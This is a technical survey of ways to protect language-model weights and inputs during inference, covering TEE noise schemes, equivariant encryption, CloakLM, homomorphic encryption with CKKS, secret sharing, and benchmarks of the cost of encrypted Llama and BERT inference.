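Added noise can in principle hide an input perfectly, but the TEE then has to remove its effect from the result. SLIP, a design for language models, shows how. It splits each weight matrix into a secret part and an exposed part. Suppose the neuron's secret part is (1, 0) and its exposed part is (2, −2). The TEE adds the noise (10, 20) to the input (5, 4) and sends (15, 24) to the GPU:

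1. The GPU returns 2·15 − 2·24 = −18.
2. The TEE subtracts the noise's own contribution, 2·10 − 2·20 = −20, which leaves 2.
3. The TEE adds the secret part, 1·5 = 5, and gets 7.

Calculating the noise's contribution takes as many multiplications as the GPU was supposed to save, so SLIP calculates it in advance. A tempting shortcut is to prepare a small set of noise vectors at startup, store their contributions, and mix them in new random proportions for every input.

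In February 2026, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that this shortcut breaks the protection. It assumes that a random mixture of old noise is as unpredictable as new noise, which is false. Suppose the TEE's noise is always some multiple *a* of (1, 2). The GPU receives (5 + a, 4 + 2a). A thief who has worked out the pattern doubles the first number and subtracts the second:

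2·(5 + a) − (4 + 2a) = 6

The answer is 6 whatever the value of *a*, so the noise has disappeared and some information about the input remains. In the attacked layers of Llama 3 8B, the noise vectors have 14,336 entries. Ten stored vectors can hide only ten of the 14,336 independent directions, which leaves 14,326 exposed.

Saini and colleagues simulated a protocol like TransLinkGuard's with ten stored noise vectors. Their attacker controls everything outside the TEE and can feed chosen inputs to it. By cancelling the noise, the attacker learns the secret order in which the TEE shuffles the data, then uses that order to restore the weights. Unlike the earlier attacks, this one needs no public model. The attack took about 6 minutes per layer for Llama 3 8B, 14 for Gemma 3 27B, 25 for Llama 3 70B and 101 for Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, the 32 layers of the smallest model would take a little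 over three hours. The restored model scored the same as the original on a set of school mathematics problems.

Storing more noise vectors only delays the attack in proportion to their number, and a TEE with 128 megabytes could hold at most about 56 for Llama 3 8B. Using fresh noise would stop the attack, but it made the model 37 to 55 times slower. With a prompt of 128 tokens, the first word of the answer took 187 seconds instead of 3.6. Even the insecure version was slow, producing 18 tokens per second compared with the unprotected model's 240.

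Noise prepared in advance can still resist these attacks if the TEE uses it only once, because there is then no pattern to find. But someone has to compute and store a supply of it. For the attacked layers of Llama 3 8B, each noise vector and its contribution take up about 74 kilobytes, or 2.4 megabytes per token across all 32 layers. A thousand tokens would use up 2.4 gigabytes.

The same shortcut undermines protection against tampering. SOTER and TSQP check the GPU by hiding test inputs with known answers among the real ones. Both build the tests from a small fixed set, ten in SOTER's case. Saini and colleagues showed that an attacker can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify everything else.

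### Equivariant encryption

The company Nesa claims to avoid nearly all of these costs with equivariant encryption, which Buban, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Encrypted Large Model Inference*. It is meant mainly to hide users' questions and answers from the machines that run a model, though the weights change form too. The owner transforms the model once, before deployment, so that it works directly on disguised data. For a calculation F and data p, the result must satisfy:

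decrypt(F(encrypt(p))) = F(p)

Shuffling is a simple example. If the owner swaps the neuron's weights to (−2, 3) and the user swaps the input to (4, 5), the output is still 7. No TEE has to restore the data after every layer, so the disguised model can run about as fast as the original.

Buban and colleagues claim "near-zero" overhead, and four of their five tests support this, with differences of less than 1 percent in either direction. In the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B took 456 seconds instead of 419, a slowdown of 8.9 percent, well outside the variation they measured. The same model showed no slowdown in vLLM with 256 requests at a time. They also say the disguised model's accuracy matches the original's. For Llama the confidence scores were almost identical, but for two versions of the language model BERT they differed by about 8 and 12 percent on average. An exact transformation should not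 cause such differences, and Buban and colleagues do not explain them.

The evidence for the scheme's security is weaker than the evidence for its speed. Homomorphic encryption relies on a hardness assumption, which means that experts believe nobody can solve a specific, long-studied mathematical problem in a reasonable time. An everyday cipher such as AES has no proof based on such a problem, but cryptographers have been trying to break it in public since before it became a standard in 2001. Buban and colleagues offer neither a hardness assumption nor a similar record of public testing. They list a "large combinatorial space" as the basis for their scheme's security, meaning there are too many possible disguises to try them all.

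A cipher needs a large number of keys, but that alone doesn't make it secure. Replacing each letter of the alphabet with another gives about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet people solve such puzzles by hand by looking for common letters. The scheme disguises text in a similar way, replacing each token with another from a vocabulary of up to 128,000. Buban and colleagues describe attacks that use common words and grammar to improve a guess step by step, but they report no test of how well these attacks work. An operator who also has the public version of a model such as Llama could try comparing it with the transformed weights, which is how attackers broke the earlier schemes. Calling the method "encryption" is premature until independent cryptographers have examined it.

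### CloakLM: hiding where the weights are

CloakLM, the June 2026 system by Jain and colleagues, scrambles the locations of a model's weights without changing their values. It is for a model owner who controls the software on a rented server but not the surrounding hardware. The attacker might record traffic on the PCIe connection or copy the GPU's memory, but has no access to the serving software. Jain and colleagues explicitly trust the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, so CloakLM offers no protection against a host operator who uses administrator rights to read the list of locations.

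When the model loads, CloakLM sends the layers to the GPU in random order. It then scatters the weights across GPU memory in 2-megabyte pages and can reshuffle them later. The GPU's address map still directs each program to the right page, so the calculation does not change. CloakLM also fills the PCIe connection with meaningless traffic to slow anyone copying data across it.

CloakLM reduced the share of address ranges in Llama 3.1 8B that corresponded to neighbouring pages of physical memory from over 91 percent to 2.4 percent. In eight hours, the researchers' attack on copied GPU memory could not rebuild even 64 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes without CloakLM. In their emulation of the Hermes attack, the accuracy of the stolen two-class classifier fell from about 90 percent to 50 percent, no better than guessing. With the meaningless traffic, copying 48 gigabytes took over 8 minutes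 instead of 45 seconds.

In tests, CloakLM did not slow the running model as long as it reshuffled the pages no more than about once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps. It added about 9 seconds to the loading time for the model with 8 billion weights and 36 seconds for one with 30 billion. Each shuffle took between 1.5 and 3 seconds.

Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They would count CloakLM as a success if rebuilding a model took more effort than training an equivalent one, but their tests fall well short of showing this. The memory attack relies on trial and error, which quickly becomes hopeless because the 32 pages in 64 megabytes can be arranged in about 10³⁵ ways.

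However, a thief does not have to guess the order of the pages at random, because each page still contains about a million weights in plaintext, at two bytes per weight. If the owner had fine-tuned a public model, the thief could compare each page with the public weights and put it back where it fits best. A 16-gigabyte model has only about 8,000 pages to place. Jain and colleagues did not test such an attack. CloakLM seems more useful for a model that is not closely related to a public one, or as an extra obstacle on a confidential GPU. Without it, someone who got past the GPU's access controls would find the weights in order.

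## Computing with weights that stay encrypted

In March 2017 the researcher Andrew Trask, who blogs as iamtrask, proposed a neural network whose weights stay encrypted while a computer calculates with them. His post, *Building Safe A.I.*, used homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result without the key. Researchers had mostly used it to hide users' data, but Trask encrypted the network instead and trained it on unencrypted data.

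He built two small examples in Python. One network learned XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The other sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and the log he printed shows it judging 788 of the first 1,042 correctly. To keep the code simple, he chose an encryption scheme that he called "possibly less secure" than the leading ones. The examples show that an encrypted network can learn, but they did not hide anything from the machine that ran them. His program decrypted each prediction to display its progress, so it held the secret key as well as the encrypted weights.

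Trask argued that companies could use this method to train valuable models on machines they don't trust. A thief who copied the encrypted network could run it, but every prediction would come out as ciphertext. This is correct if the encryption holds and the thief can't get anyone to decrypt the predictions, though the second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Trask also argued that the owner could send the network to one company to train on its private data, take it back, re-encrypt it under a new key and send it to the next. Trask further suggested that a human with the key could contain a superintelligent AI this way, but a commenter on a later post, *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, pointed out that there is little reason to run a system whose output nobody can see.

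### A toy scheme

A toy version of homomorphic encryption is small enough to work through by hand. The secret key is 7. To encrypt a number m, the owner picks a random number a and a small random error e, and calculates the pair

(a, 7a + 10m + e)

keeping only the remainder after division by 1,000. The weights of the example neuron, 3 and −2, might become:

3 → (12, 7·12 + 30 + 1) = (12, 115)

−2 → (25, 7·25 − 20 − 1) = (25, 154)

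The host operator has these two pairs and the input (5, 4), but not the key. The operator's machine multiplies and adds the pairs as if they were ordinary numbers:

5·(12, 115) + 4·(25, 154) = (160, 1191) → (160, 191)

Whoever has the key subtracts 7 times the first number from the second:

191 − 7·160 = −929 → 71

Dividing by the scale of 10 gives 7.1, which rounds to 7, the neuron's correct output. The host has done the multiplications without learning the weights or the result. Someone who records traffic on the PCIe connection, copies the GPU's memory or measures the chip's radiation during this calculation would find only ciphertexts.

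The errors make such a scheme hard to break. Each ciphertext is an equation with the key as its unknown, and without errors a thief who knew a few of the weights could solve for the key with school algebra. In a real scheme, the key consists of a thousand or more numbers, and the errors turn the algebra into a problem called learning with errors. The scheme therefore rests on a hardness assumption, which Nesa's equivariant encryption lacks. The toy scheme is insecure because a thief could try all 1,000 keys and keep the one that turns every ciphertext into a plausible weight.

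### Why noise limits the calculation

The errors, usually called noise, grow as the machine calculates. In the example, the errors of +1 and −1 nearly cancelled, since 5·1 + 4·(−1) = 1. If both had been +1, the second ciphertext would have been (25, 156) and the total error 9. The key holder would have got 79 instead of 71, read it as 7.9 and rounded it to 8, with nothing in the ciphertext to show that the answer was wrong.

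A larger scale leaves more room for noise. With a scale of 100 and a modulus of 10,000 (the number the scheme divides by to get the remainder), the same errors give 709, or 7.09 after dividing by the scale, which rounds correctly. But a real neuron may add thousands of products, so a real scheme needs very large numbers. A larger modulus weakens the encryption unless the owner lengthens the key to match, and the larger modulus and longer key both slow every operation.

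Multiplying two ciphertexts together is much worse than adding them. Suppose the next step squares the neuron's output, as some encrypted networks do. The hidden value 71 becomes:

71·71 = 5041

Multiplying has also squared the scale, from 10 to 100, so 5,041 represents 50.41. That rounds to 50, although 7·7 is 49. With a modulus of 1,000 the result would be useless, because only the remainder, 41, would be left.

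Gomez, Ibarrondo and colleagues, in *Security for Distributed Machine Learning based Software*, describe this limit as a noise budget. It starts at a positive number, falls with each operation (more for a multiplication than for an addition) and reaches zero when the ciphertext can no longer be decrypted. Designers can set a larger budget if they know in advance how many multiplications will run in sequence. A deep network may need more of these than any practical budget allows.

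The solution is bootstrapping, which Craig Gentry introduced along with the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009. The owner gives the host an encrypted copy of the secret key. To refresh the ciphertext (160, 191), the host runs the decryption on encrypted numbers. It calculates 191 − 160·[7], where [7] is the encrypted key, then removes the multiples of 1,000 and rounds off the error, without seeing any of the values. The result is a new ciphertext of the same number, 7. Its noise comes only from the refreshing procedure, so the calculation can continue. Bootstrapping is slow because removing the multiples and rounding take many operations when the host can only add and multiply.

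### CKKS

Most recent work on encrypted neural networks uses CKKS, a scheme named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It does approximate calculations with fractions, which suits neural networks because they tolerate small rounding errors. In the toy example, a CKKS-style scheme would return 7.1 and treat the extra 0.1 as a rounding error.

CKKS packs many numbers, often thousands, into one ciphertext and processes them all at once. The neuron's two weights would share a ciphertext, and the calculation would have three steps:

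1. Multiply the packed weights by the packed inputs: (3, −2) × (5, 4) = (15, −8).
2. Rotate a copy of the result by one place: (−8, 15).
3. Add the two: (7, 7).

Rotation is needed to add numbers that are in different places. *Encrypted Machine Learning*, a university talk on adapting networks to CKKS, recommends using as few multiplications and rotations as possible.

To control the scale, CKKS rescales after each multiplication. If the toy scheme had a modulus of 1,000,000, rescaling would divide both the hidden value and the modulus by 10. The squared output of 5041 would become 504, the scale would return to 10, and the modulus would shrink to 100,000. Each multiplication therefore uses up part of the modulus, and when too little remains, the host has to bootstrap. In CKKS, bootstrapping restores the modulus but does not remove the accumulated error, so a long calculation slowly loses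 precision.

The host needs some keys to compute with encrypted weights. A tutorial by the software company JuliaHub, *Machine learning on encrypted data without decrypting it*, describes an evaluation key for these calculations, in addition to the usual public and private keys. The host can hold the evaluation and public keys without being able to read the encrypted data.

*ReBoot* (2025) uses CKKS and bootstrapping to update a network's weights during training while they remain encrypted, which Trask attempted with a weaker scheme. It trains layers with small local classifiers, which shortens the chain of multiplications needed to correct each weight.

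### Steps that are neither additions nor multiplications

A network applies simple non-linear functions between its matrix multiplications. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A host can't apply ReLU to a ciphertext because it can't tell whether the encrypted number is negative, so designers replace such functions with polynomials, which need only additions and multiplications.

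Trask approximated the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with the first terms of its Taylor series:

1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480

The polynomial is accurate near zero but fails badly further away. For the neuron's output of 7, it gives about 30.1 instead of 0.999. A month after Trask's post, Dahl used the same polynomial to train similar networks with a different method, secret sharing (*Private Deep Learning with MPC*, 2017). The simplest network learned its task, but in a network with one more layer, the errors jumped to about 10²² within roughly 100 rounds of training. Dahl could not tell how Trask had avoided this, and guessed that smaller starting weights and a short training run had helped.

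Adding more terms to the series made the network collapse faster. Dahl then fitted a new polynomial to the sigmoid over the range from −10 to 10. It gives 0.999 for an input of 7. With this polynomial, the network trained for 10,000 rounds without collapsing, though it still got one of eight answers wrong. The new polynomial also fails outside that range, giving about 69 for an input of 15. The approximation causes these failures, and they would happen without encryption, but encryption makes them harder to notice because nobody can inspect the intermediate values.

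Many designers avoid the problem by building the network from suitable functions before they train it. *PRISM* (2025) leaves out ReLU and max-pooling, a step that keeps the largest number in each group. It trains the network on readable data, then runs it on encrypted inputs. An owner who has already trained an ordinary model must either retrain it or replace its functions and accept some loss of accuracy.

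The host can also send the encrypted value to a party that can decrypt it, apply the function and encrypt the result again. *Computation on Encrypted Data using Data Flow Authentication* (2017) uses a small trusted module inside Intel SGX for this. In one evaluation of a network with encrypted weights and inputs, the host itself performed 1,096 operations on encrypted data and passed another 620 to the module. Those 620 took up nearly all the running time.

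Letting the user apply the function is riskier. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), the server runs a model on encrypted genetic data and relies on the client, who has the key, for steps between segments of the network. The client therefore sees each segment's input and output, the combination that ShadowNet's added noise is meant to hide from a thief. According to the study, a client could recover each segment's weights by ordinary regression, and keeping the model on the server deters only casual copying.

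### Encrypting the input or encrypting the weights

The phrase "encrypted neural network" usually means that the user's input is encrypted while the weights remain readable. *Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko and colleagues, 2014) established this approach with the example of a hospital that wants a prediction from a company's model but is not allowed to reveal its patients' files. The hospital encrypts the data, the company's server calculates a prediction without decrypting the data, and the hospital decrypts the answer.

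*EncryptedLLM* uses the same arrangement for the language model GPT-2. *FHEON* (2025), a toolkit for building such networks, encrypts the user's data but loads the weights from ordinary spreadsheet-style files. *Homomorphic Encryptions for Privacy Preserving Vision* (2026) puts "encrypted" in quotation marks when describing its networks and states that the weights are not encrypted.

This protects the user's data but doesn't protect the weights from a thief who breaks into the server. Zama, a company that sells homomorphic encryption software, explains in *360 Privacy for Machine Learning* that the user's privacy doesn't depend on encrypting the weights, and that a company can protect its model by running it on servers it trusts. That is sensible advice for an owner with such servers, but an owner who has to run the model on someone else's machine needs to encrypt the weights.

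Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, give another reason to keep weights encrypted, since weights can reveal the data used in training. They studied image classifiers built by transfer learning, where the owner replaces the last layer of a public network and trains only the new layer. They trained a second network on 2.56 million similar classifiers to reconstruct training images from the new layer's weights. When a classifier had learned from only ten images, the reconstruction closely matched one of them in 39 to 64 percent of cases, depending on the image collection. Adding enough noise during the classifier's training to stop the attack lowered its accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on the two collections where they tested this defence.

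They later proposed a solution and renamed the paper after it, *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption*. As in Trask's proposal, the inputs stay readable while the newly trained weights are encrypted, and only someone with the private key can read the classifier's decision. This suits transfer learning particularly well because the public part of the network can run at full speed on readable numbers. If the private part is a single final layer, the host only has to multiply known inputs by encrypted weights and add the results, as in the toy example, with no non-linear step or bootstrapping. A company whose private weights fill every layer does not have this advantage.

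*PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024) encrypts only part of a network that the user runs. It selects the neurons that contribute most to the network's accuracy, encrypts them with CKKS and leaves the rest readable. The user runs the network up to and including the encrypted neurons, multiplies their results by a random number to hide them from the owner, and sends them to the owner for decryption. If a result is 7 and the random number is 3, the owner sees 21 and returns it, and the user divides by 3 to recover 7.

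This saves a lot of computation, but the user learns the true results of the encrypted part. If that part is a single layer and the user knows its inputs, they can recover its weights by regression, as with the genomic model. Ren and colleagues assume that users don't have the owner's training data, but a thief with a modest amount of similar data might retrain the missing neurons, as with NNSplitter.

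Gomez and colleagues encrypt both the weights and the inputs, so that the host can read neither. If square brackets stand for encryption, a layer becomes:

[z] = [W]·[a] + [b]

Here a is the layer's input, W its weights, b its biases and z its result. The host can combine the two sets of ciphertexts only if they were produced with the same key. *Machine Learning in Precision Medicine to Preserve Privacy via Encryption* (2021) states that the user has to encrypt medical data with the same public key as the model.

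*PRICE* (2026), an image-recognition system, also uses the last arrangement below. The cloud stores an encrypted final layer and receives encrypted features to classify.

| What is encrypted | Who runs the calculation | Who has the private key | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Model owner's server | User | Xie and colleagues, *EncryptedLLM*, *FHEON* |
| Weights | User or untrusted host | Model owner, or someone the owner trusts | Trask, Ren and colleagues, Maciazek and Allison |
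| Input and weights | Untrusted host | A party that both sides trust | Gomez and colleagues, *PRICE* |

### Splitting the weights between companies

Secret sharing hides weights without an encryption key. The owner splits each weight into random-looking parts, called shares, that add up to it, and gives them to different companies. For the example neuron:

3 = 20 + (−17)

−2 = 9 + (−11)

Company A gets (20, 9) and company B gets (−17, −11). Both receive the input (5, 4) and calculate as usual:

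A: 5·20 + 4·9 = 136

B: 5·(−17) + 4·(−11) = −129

The two results add up to 7. Company A cannot work out the first weight from its share of 20, because the other share could be anything. This is strictly true only if the owner picks shares at random from a fixed range, with every value equally likely, and sums wrap around when they pass the end of the range. Dahl did this by taking remainders after division by the prime number 10,000,019. A single share then reveals nothing about the weight, however much computing power its holder has, so this part of the method does not depend on an unsolved mathematical problem.

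The companies can add shared numbers without communicating, but multiplying two shared numbers is harder. Suppose they need to square the 7:

(136 − 129)² = 136² − 2·136·129 + 129² = 49

Company A can calculate 136² and company B can calculate 129², but the middle term needs both secrets. Dahl solved this by adding a third company, splitting each number into three shares and giving each company two of them. At least one company then has both shares in any pair and can multiply them. The companies split their results into fresh random shares and exchange these before the next step.

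Non-linear functions again need special treatment. Neither company can tell from its own number, 136 or −129, whether the sum is positive, so neither can apply ReLU by itself. The companies can use a polynomial, as Dahl did, or a longer protocol that compares hidden numbers over several rounds of messages. According to Dahl, splitting numbers between companies takes little computation but a lot of communication, while homomorphic encryption takes a lot of computation but little communication.

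Trask's post now refers readers to OpenMined, an open-source project on private machine learning. OpenMined's tutorial *Encrypted Deep Learning Classification with PyTorch & PySyft* uses two secret-sharing protocols, SecureNN and SPDZ.

The weakness of secret sharing is collusion. If companies A and B compare shares, they can add 20 and −17 to get the weight. In Dahl's version, any two of the three companies have all three shares between them. An intruder who breaks into enough of the companies can also recover the weight, as can a cloud operator if all the companies rent its machines. The owner could prevent collusion by running one of the parties, as long as the others can't recover the weights without it, but would then have to take part in every calculation.

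### Who has the key

With homomorphic encryption, someone has to decrypt the output before anyone can use it. The key that decrypts the output also decrypts the weights, so the user cannot be given both the key and the encrypted weights. If the user has the key and the host has the encrypted weights, the two can still steal the model by working together.

The owner can keep the key and decrypt every output, but then a customer can't run the model independently, because the owner must be reachable for each request. *PRICE* gives the key to a trusted computer near the user, and recommends using a TEE if no computer there is fully trusted. A TEE brings back the hardware risks described earlier, including attacks like TEE.fail. The TEE would do much less than in confidential computing, because it would only decrypt outputs and never load the weights. But an attacker who extracted its key and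 copied the encrypted weights could decrypt the whole model.

The owner can also split the key itself, so that several parties have to agree to each decryption. In the toy scheme, the key 7 could become 3 + 4. For the output (160, 191), one party would calculate 3·160 = 480 and the other 4·160 = 640:

191 − 480 − 640 = −929 → 71

Neither party needs to see the full key. A real scheme adds noise to these partial results so that they don't reveal the key shares.

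The host can learn the secret weights without having the key if the key holder decrypts whatever the host sends. Suppose the host sends (12, 115) and claims that it is the neuron's output. The key holder subtracts 84, gets 31 and returns 3, which is the secret first weight. The host could add an encrypted zero to make the ciphertext look new. Ren and colleagues rule out this attack by assuming that everyone follows the protocol, though they may try to learn what they can from it. That assumption may be reasonable between two hospitals, but not when a thief controls the host.

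CKKS adds a less obvious danger, because its decrypted values still contain the noise. If the key holder returns the raw value of 7.1 for the ciphertext (160, 191), the host knows that:

191 − 160·key = 71 (modulo 1,000)

Only 40 of the 1,000 possible keys satisfy this equation, and further outputs rule out more until the host knows the key. Rounding the answer to 7, or adding fresh noise to it, prevents the host from writing an exact equation. This precaution matters more when the weights are encrypted than when the input is, because the key holder often returns answers to the party that has the ciphertexts. In the genomic study, the client encrypts its results again before returning them, so the server never sees the decrypted values, but it still chooses which ciphertexts the client decrypts.

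### Checking that the host did the right calculation

Basic homomorphic encryption provides secrecy but no proof that the host ran the right model. A host that adds 10 to the second part of the output changes (160, 191) to (160, 201). The key holder then gets 81 and reads it as 8 instead of 7, so the host has altered the answer without knowing what it was. The host could also run a model that needs less computation or reuse an old ciphertext.

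An ordinary authentication tag can't fix this, because it detects every change to a ciphertext, and the host has to change the ciphertexts to calculate. The 2017 design with the SGX module uses encryption that permits only planned changes. The module checks that each value it receives came from operations the program allows, so it would reject an encrypted weight presented as an output. The owner has to trust the module, but it is far smaller than a whole protected server.

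In *SecTL*, Madi, Stan and colleagues combine homomorphic encryption with verifiable computing, in which the host returns a mathematical proof that it did the agreed calculation. Checking the proof takes the recipient less work than repeating the calculation. They note that homomorphic encryption needs a lot of computation and that the proof systems can express only a limited range of calculations. Like Maciazek and Allison, they use transfer learning to keep the encrypted part small.

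Secret sharing has the same problem. If company A reports 137 instead of 136, the combined answer changes from 7 to 8, and company B can't detect the change. The full SPDZ protocol attaches a secret check value to every shared number, and the companies update the check values as they calculate. A company that alters its result could produce the matching check value only by a lucky guess, so the others can reject the answer before using it.

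## The cost of computing on encrypted weights

The language model Llama 3 8B normally processes a 128-token prompt in about 0.03 seconds on one H100 GPU. In *Cerium* (2025), Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues ran it on a prompt encrypted with CKKS, which took 370 seconds on the same type of GPU, roughly 12,000 times as long. By comparison, confidential computing reduces a GPU's speed by between about 1 and 39 percent.

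The 370-second computation kept only the prompt secret, because the server still held the weights in readable form. The same is true of five similar systems, called THOR, AEGIS, Themis, TurboFHE and Cachemir. None of them has run a language model with encrypted weights, so any estimate of the computation required has to come from the results for encrypted prompts.

### Reading an encrypted prompt

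In 2016, CryptoNets showed that a small network could recognise handwritten digits in encrypted images. THOR, published by Moon, Yoo and colleagues in 2025, is the usual point of comparison for language models. It ran BERT-Base, a model with about 110 million weights that classifies text but does not write it, in 602 seconds on one A100. Fan, Chen and colleagues call this an end-to-end run in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), but Jayashankar and colleagues say that the THOR team timed the components separately and added up the times.

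Adding up the costs of components can give the wrong total, because it may leave out the work of managing more data than the GPU's memory can hold. Later systems ran their models from start to finish. In *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a system called AEGIS to divide BERT-Base among four A100s. Fan and colleagues' system, Themis, ran all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B on a single H100. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran both models on one to eight GPUs of several kinds.

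| System | Model | GPUs | Time for about 128 tokens | GPU time, compared with plaintext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-Base | 1 A100 | 602 s (possibly a sum of parts) | 67,000 times |
| AEGIS | BERT-Base | 4 A100s | 192.8 s | 86,000 times |
| Cerium | BERT-Base | 1 A100 | 66.1 s | 7,300 times |
| TurboFHE | BERT-Base | 1 A100 | 24.6 s | 2,700 times |
| TurboFHE | BERT-Base | 8 H100s | 4.9 s | 5,600 times |
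| Cerium | Llama 3 8B | 1 H100 | 370 s | 12,000 times |
| Themis | Llama 3 8B | 1 H100 | 366.4 s | 12,000 times |
| TurboFHE | Llama 3 8B | 1 H100 | 94.5 s | 3,000 times |
| Cerium | Llama 3 8B | 8 B200s | 43 s | 17,000 times |
| TurboFHE | Llama 3 8B | 8 H100s | 25.3 s | 7,000 times |

The last column gives each time multiplied by the number of GPUs, then divided by the plaintext time that Jayashankar and colleagues measured on one GPU of the same type. They rounded most of those plaintext times to a single digit, so the ratios are rough.

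TurboFHE's first result is the most informative because it comes from running THOR's own published program. Better scheduling and GPU code cut the program's time from 602 seconds to 24.6 on the same type of card, so most of the original delay came from the software, not the cryptography. Jayashankar and colleagues found similar waste. Their BERT-Base run on one B200 initially took 266 seconds. Compressing the encoded weights cut that to 82 seconds, and reusing memory instead of requesting more for every intermediate value cut it to 33.

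Much of the remaining time goes on bootstrapping, the refreshing step that lets a long calculation continue. Reading one prompt with Llama 3 8B takes 5,890 bootstraps in Cerium, and a single bootstrap takes 14.5 milliseconds on a B200:

5,890 × 0.0145 s ≈ 85 s

That is about a third of the 241 seconds that the whole run took on that card.

Using more GPUs makes processing faster but raises the cost of each prompt. In tests by You and colleagues, eight H100s processed the Llama prompt 3.7 times as fast as one, so each prompt used about twice as much GPU time. A single bootstrap is especially hard to split across GPUs. On RTX 4090 cards, which have slow connections to each other, it took 33.5 milliseconds whether one card was available or eight.

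Long prompts take disproportionately longer, since a language model compares every token with the others. On four A100s, AEGIS took 192.8 seconds for 128 tokens, 544 seconds for 512, and 84 minutes for 2,048. The longest prompt had 16 times as many tokens as the shortest and took 26 times as long.

Encryption did little harm to accuracy where researchers checked. Cerium's BERT-Base scored 69.3 percent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the same as without encryption. AEGIS reached 92.3 percent at judging whether film reviews are positive, but Gong and colleagues give no unencrypted score for comparison. For Llama, You and colleagues report only that the numbers in the final layer were off by about 0.035 percent. That error is small, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers changed.

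These scores also may not hold for unusual text, because the polynomials that replace non-linear functions fail outside a limited range of values, as Dahl found. Fan and colleagues choose the range by measuring the values that occur when the model processes sample texts. They add safety margins and checks because a future prompt could still produce values outside it.

### Writing an answer

The model runs once to read the prompt and produce the first token of its answer, then again for each further token. Ordinary software avoids most of the repeated work with a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that each later run processes only the newest one. Earlier encrypted systems had no efficient way to add to such a cache. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) introduced a cache that the server can extend while everything in it stays encrypted.

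Processing one token at a time wastes space. Each of their ciphertexts has room for 32,768 numbers, but Llama 3 8B represents a token as a list of only 4,096. Filling the rest with zeros would waste seven-eighths of every multiplication. Cachemir puts eight copies of the list into the ciphertext instead, and multiplies each copy by different weights. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights then needs

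4,096 · 4,096 / 32,768 = 512

multiplications, compared with 4,096 when zeros fill the gaps. The number of rotations, which are also slow, falls from 375 to 52.

Yu and colleagues put the time for Llama 3 8B at 3.02 seconds per layer on one A100 GPU, including 1.78 seconds for bootstrapping. The model has 32 layers, so each token takes about 97 seconds, and an answer of 200 tokens would take more than five hours. These figures assume a prompt of 64 tokens and a total length of 512. On a server processor without a GPU, a single token would take over four hours.

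Without encryption, an A100 needs at least 8 milliseconds per token to read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights from memory, at about 2 terabytes per second. Cachemir is therefore up to 12,000 times slower for a single user, about the same slowdown as Cerium's when processing a prompt.

Yu and colleagues estimated the 97 seconds by timing each module of the model and adding the results, and a complete run could well be slower. They say the encoded weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, while the A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the machine would have to fetch most of the weights from host memory for every token. When Jayashankar and colleagues had the GPU fetch Llama's weights only as they were needed, one prompt took 3,334 seconds. Planning the transfers in advance cut that to 275 seconds.

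Yu and colleagues also applied their method to two smaller models, GPT-2 and TinyLlama. Across all three models, they calculate that Cachemir is 11 to 133 times faster than earlier methods, which had no encrypted cache. This comparison is also partly theoretical, since they worked out the earlier methods' times from the number of operations.

The accuracy test used a version of Llama with its non-linear functions replaced by the approximations that CKKS requires. This version scored 71.6 percent at recognising paraphrases, compared with 71.3 percent for the original, and predicted Wikipedia text equally well. The test apparently did not include the noise that encryption would add.

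### What encrypting the weights would add

All these systems multiply encrypted inputs by readable weights. Encrypting the weights too would turn each of these steps into a multiplication of two ciphertexts, which takes more work. The toy scheme from the previous section, in which the key k turns a ciphertext (a, b) into b − k·a, shows why. Multiplying two ciphertexts means multiplying two such expressions:

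(b₁ − k·a₁)·(b₂ − k·a₂) = b₁b₂ − k·(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁) + k²·a₁a₂

Multiplying two ciphertexts gives a result with three parts instead of two, and decryption has to multiply the third part by k², the square of the key. If the host left it there, ciphertexts would grow with every multiplication. The host therefore uses an extra key, in effect an encrypted copy of k², to merge the third part into the other two, a step called relinearisation.

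Yu and colleagues timed both kinds of multiplication on a GPU. The times depend on how many further multiplications the ciphertext can still take before it needs bootstrapping:

| Multiplications left | Encrypted × readable | Encrypted × encrypted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 µs | 223 µs | 3.4 |
| 4 | 88 µs | 319 µs | 3.6 |
| 7 | 158 µs | 460 µs | 2.9 |
| 13 | 179 µs | 817 µs | 4.6 |

The whole model would slow down by less than these ratios suggest, because multiplying by the weight matrices takes only about 0.69 of Cachemir's 3.02 seconds per layer. If that part took 3.5 times as long, a layer would take about 4.7 seconds and a token about 2.5 minutes instead of 1.6. Even these estimates may be too high, because some of the 0.69 seconds goes on rotations, which would not slow down, and because a program can add up many products before relinearising them once, as AEGIS does.

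Encrypting the weights would add little to the keys the host must store. Even when the weights are readable, the host needs a relinearisation key, because the attention step multiplies encrypted values by each other, and it needs keys for the rotations. Gong and colleagues count about 20 gigabytes of keys for BERT-Base, and Jayashankar and colleagues give 10 to 50 gigabytes as typical. The more awkward problem is that weights and inputs must be encrypted under the same key, so an owner whose customers each use their own key has to supply a separate encrypted copy of the model for each of them.

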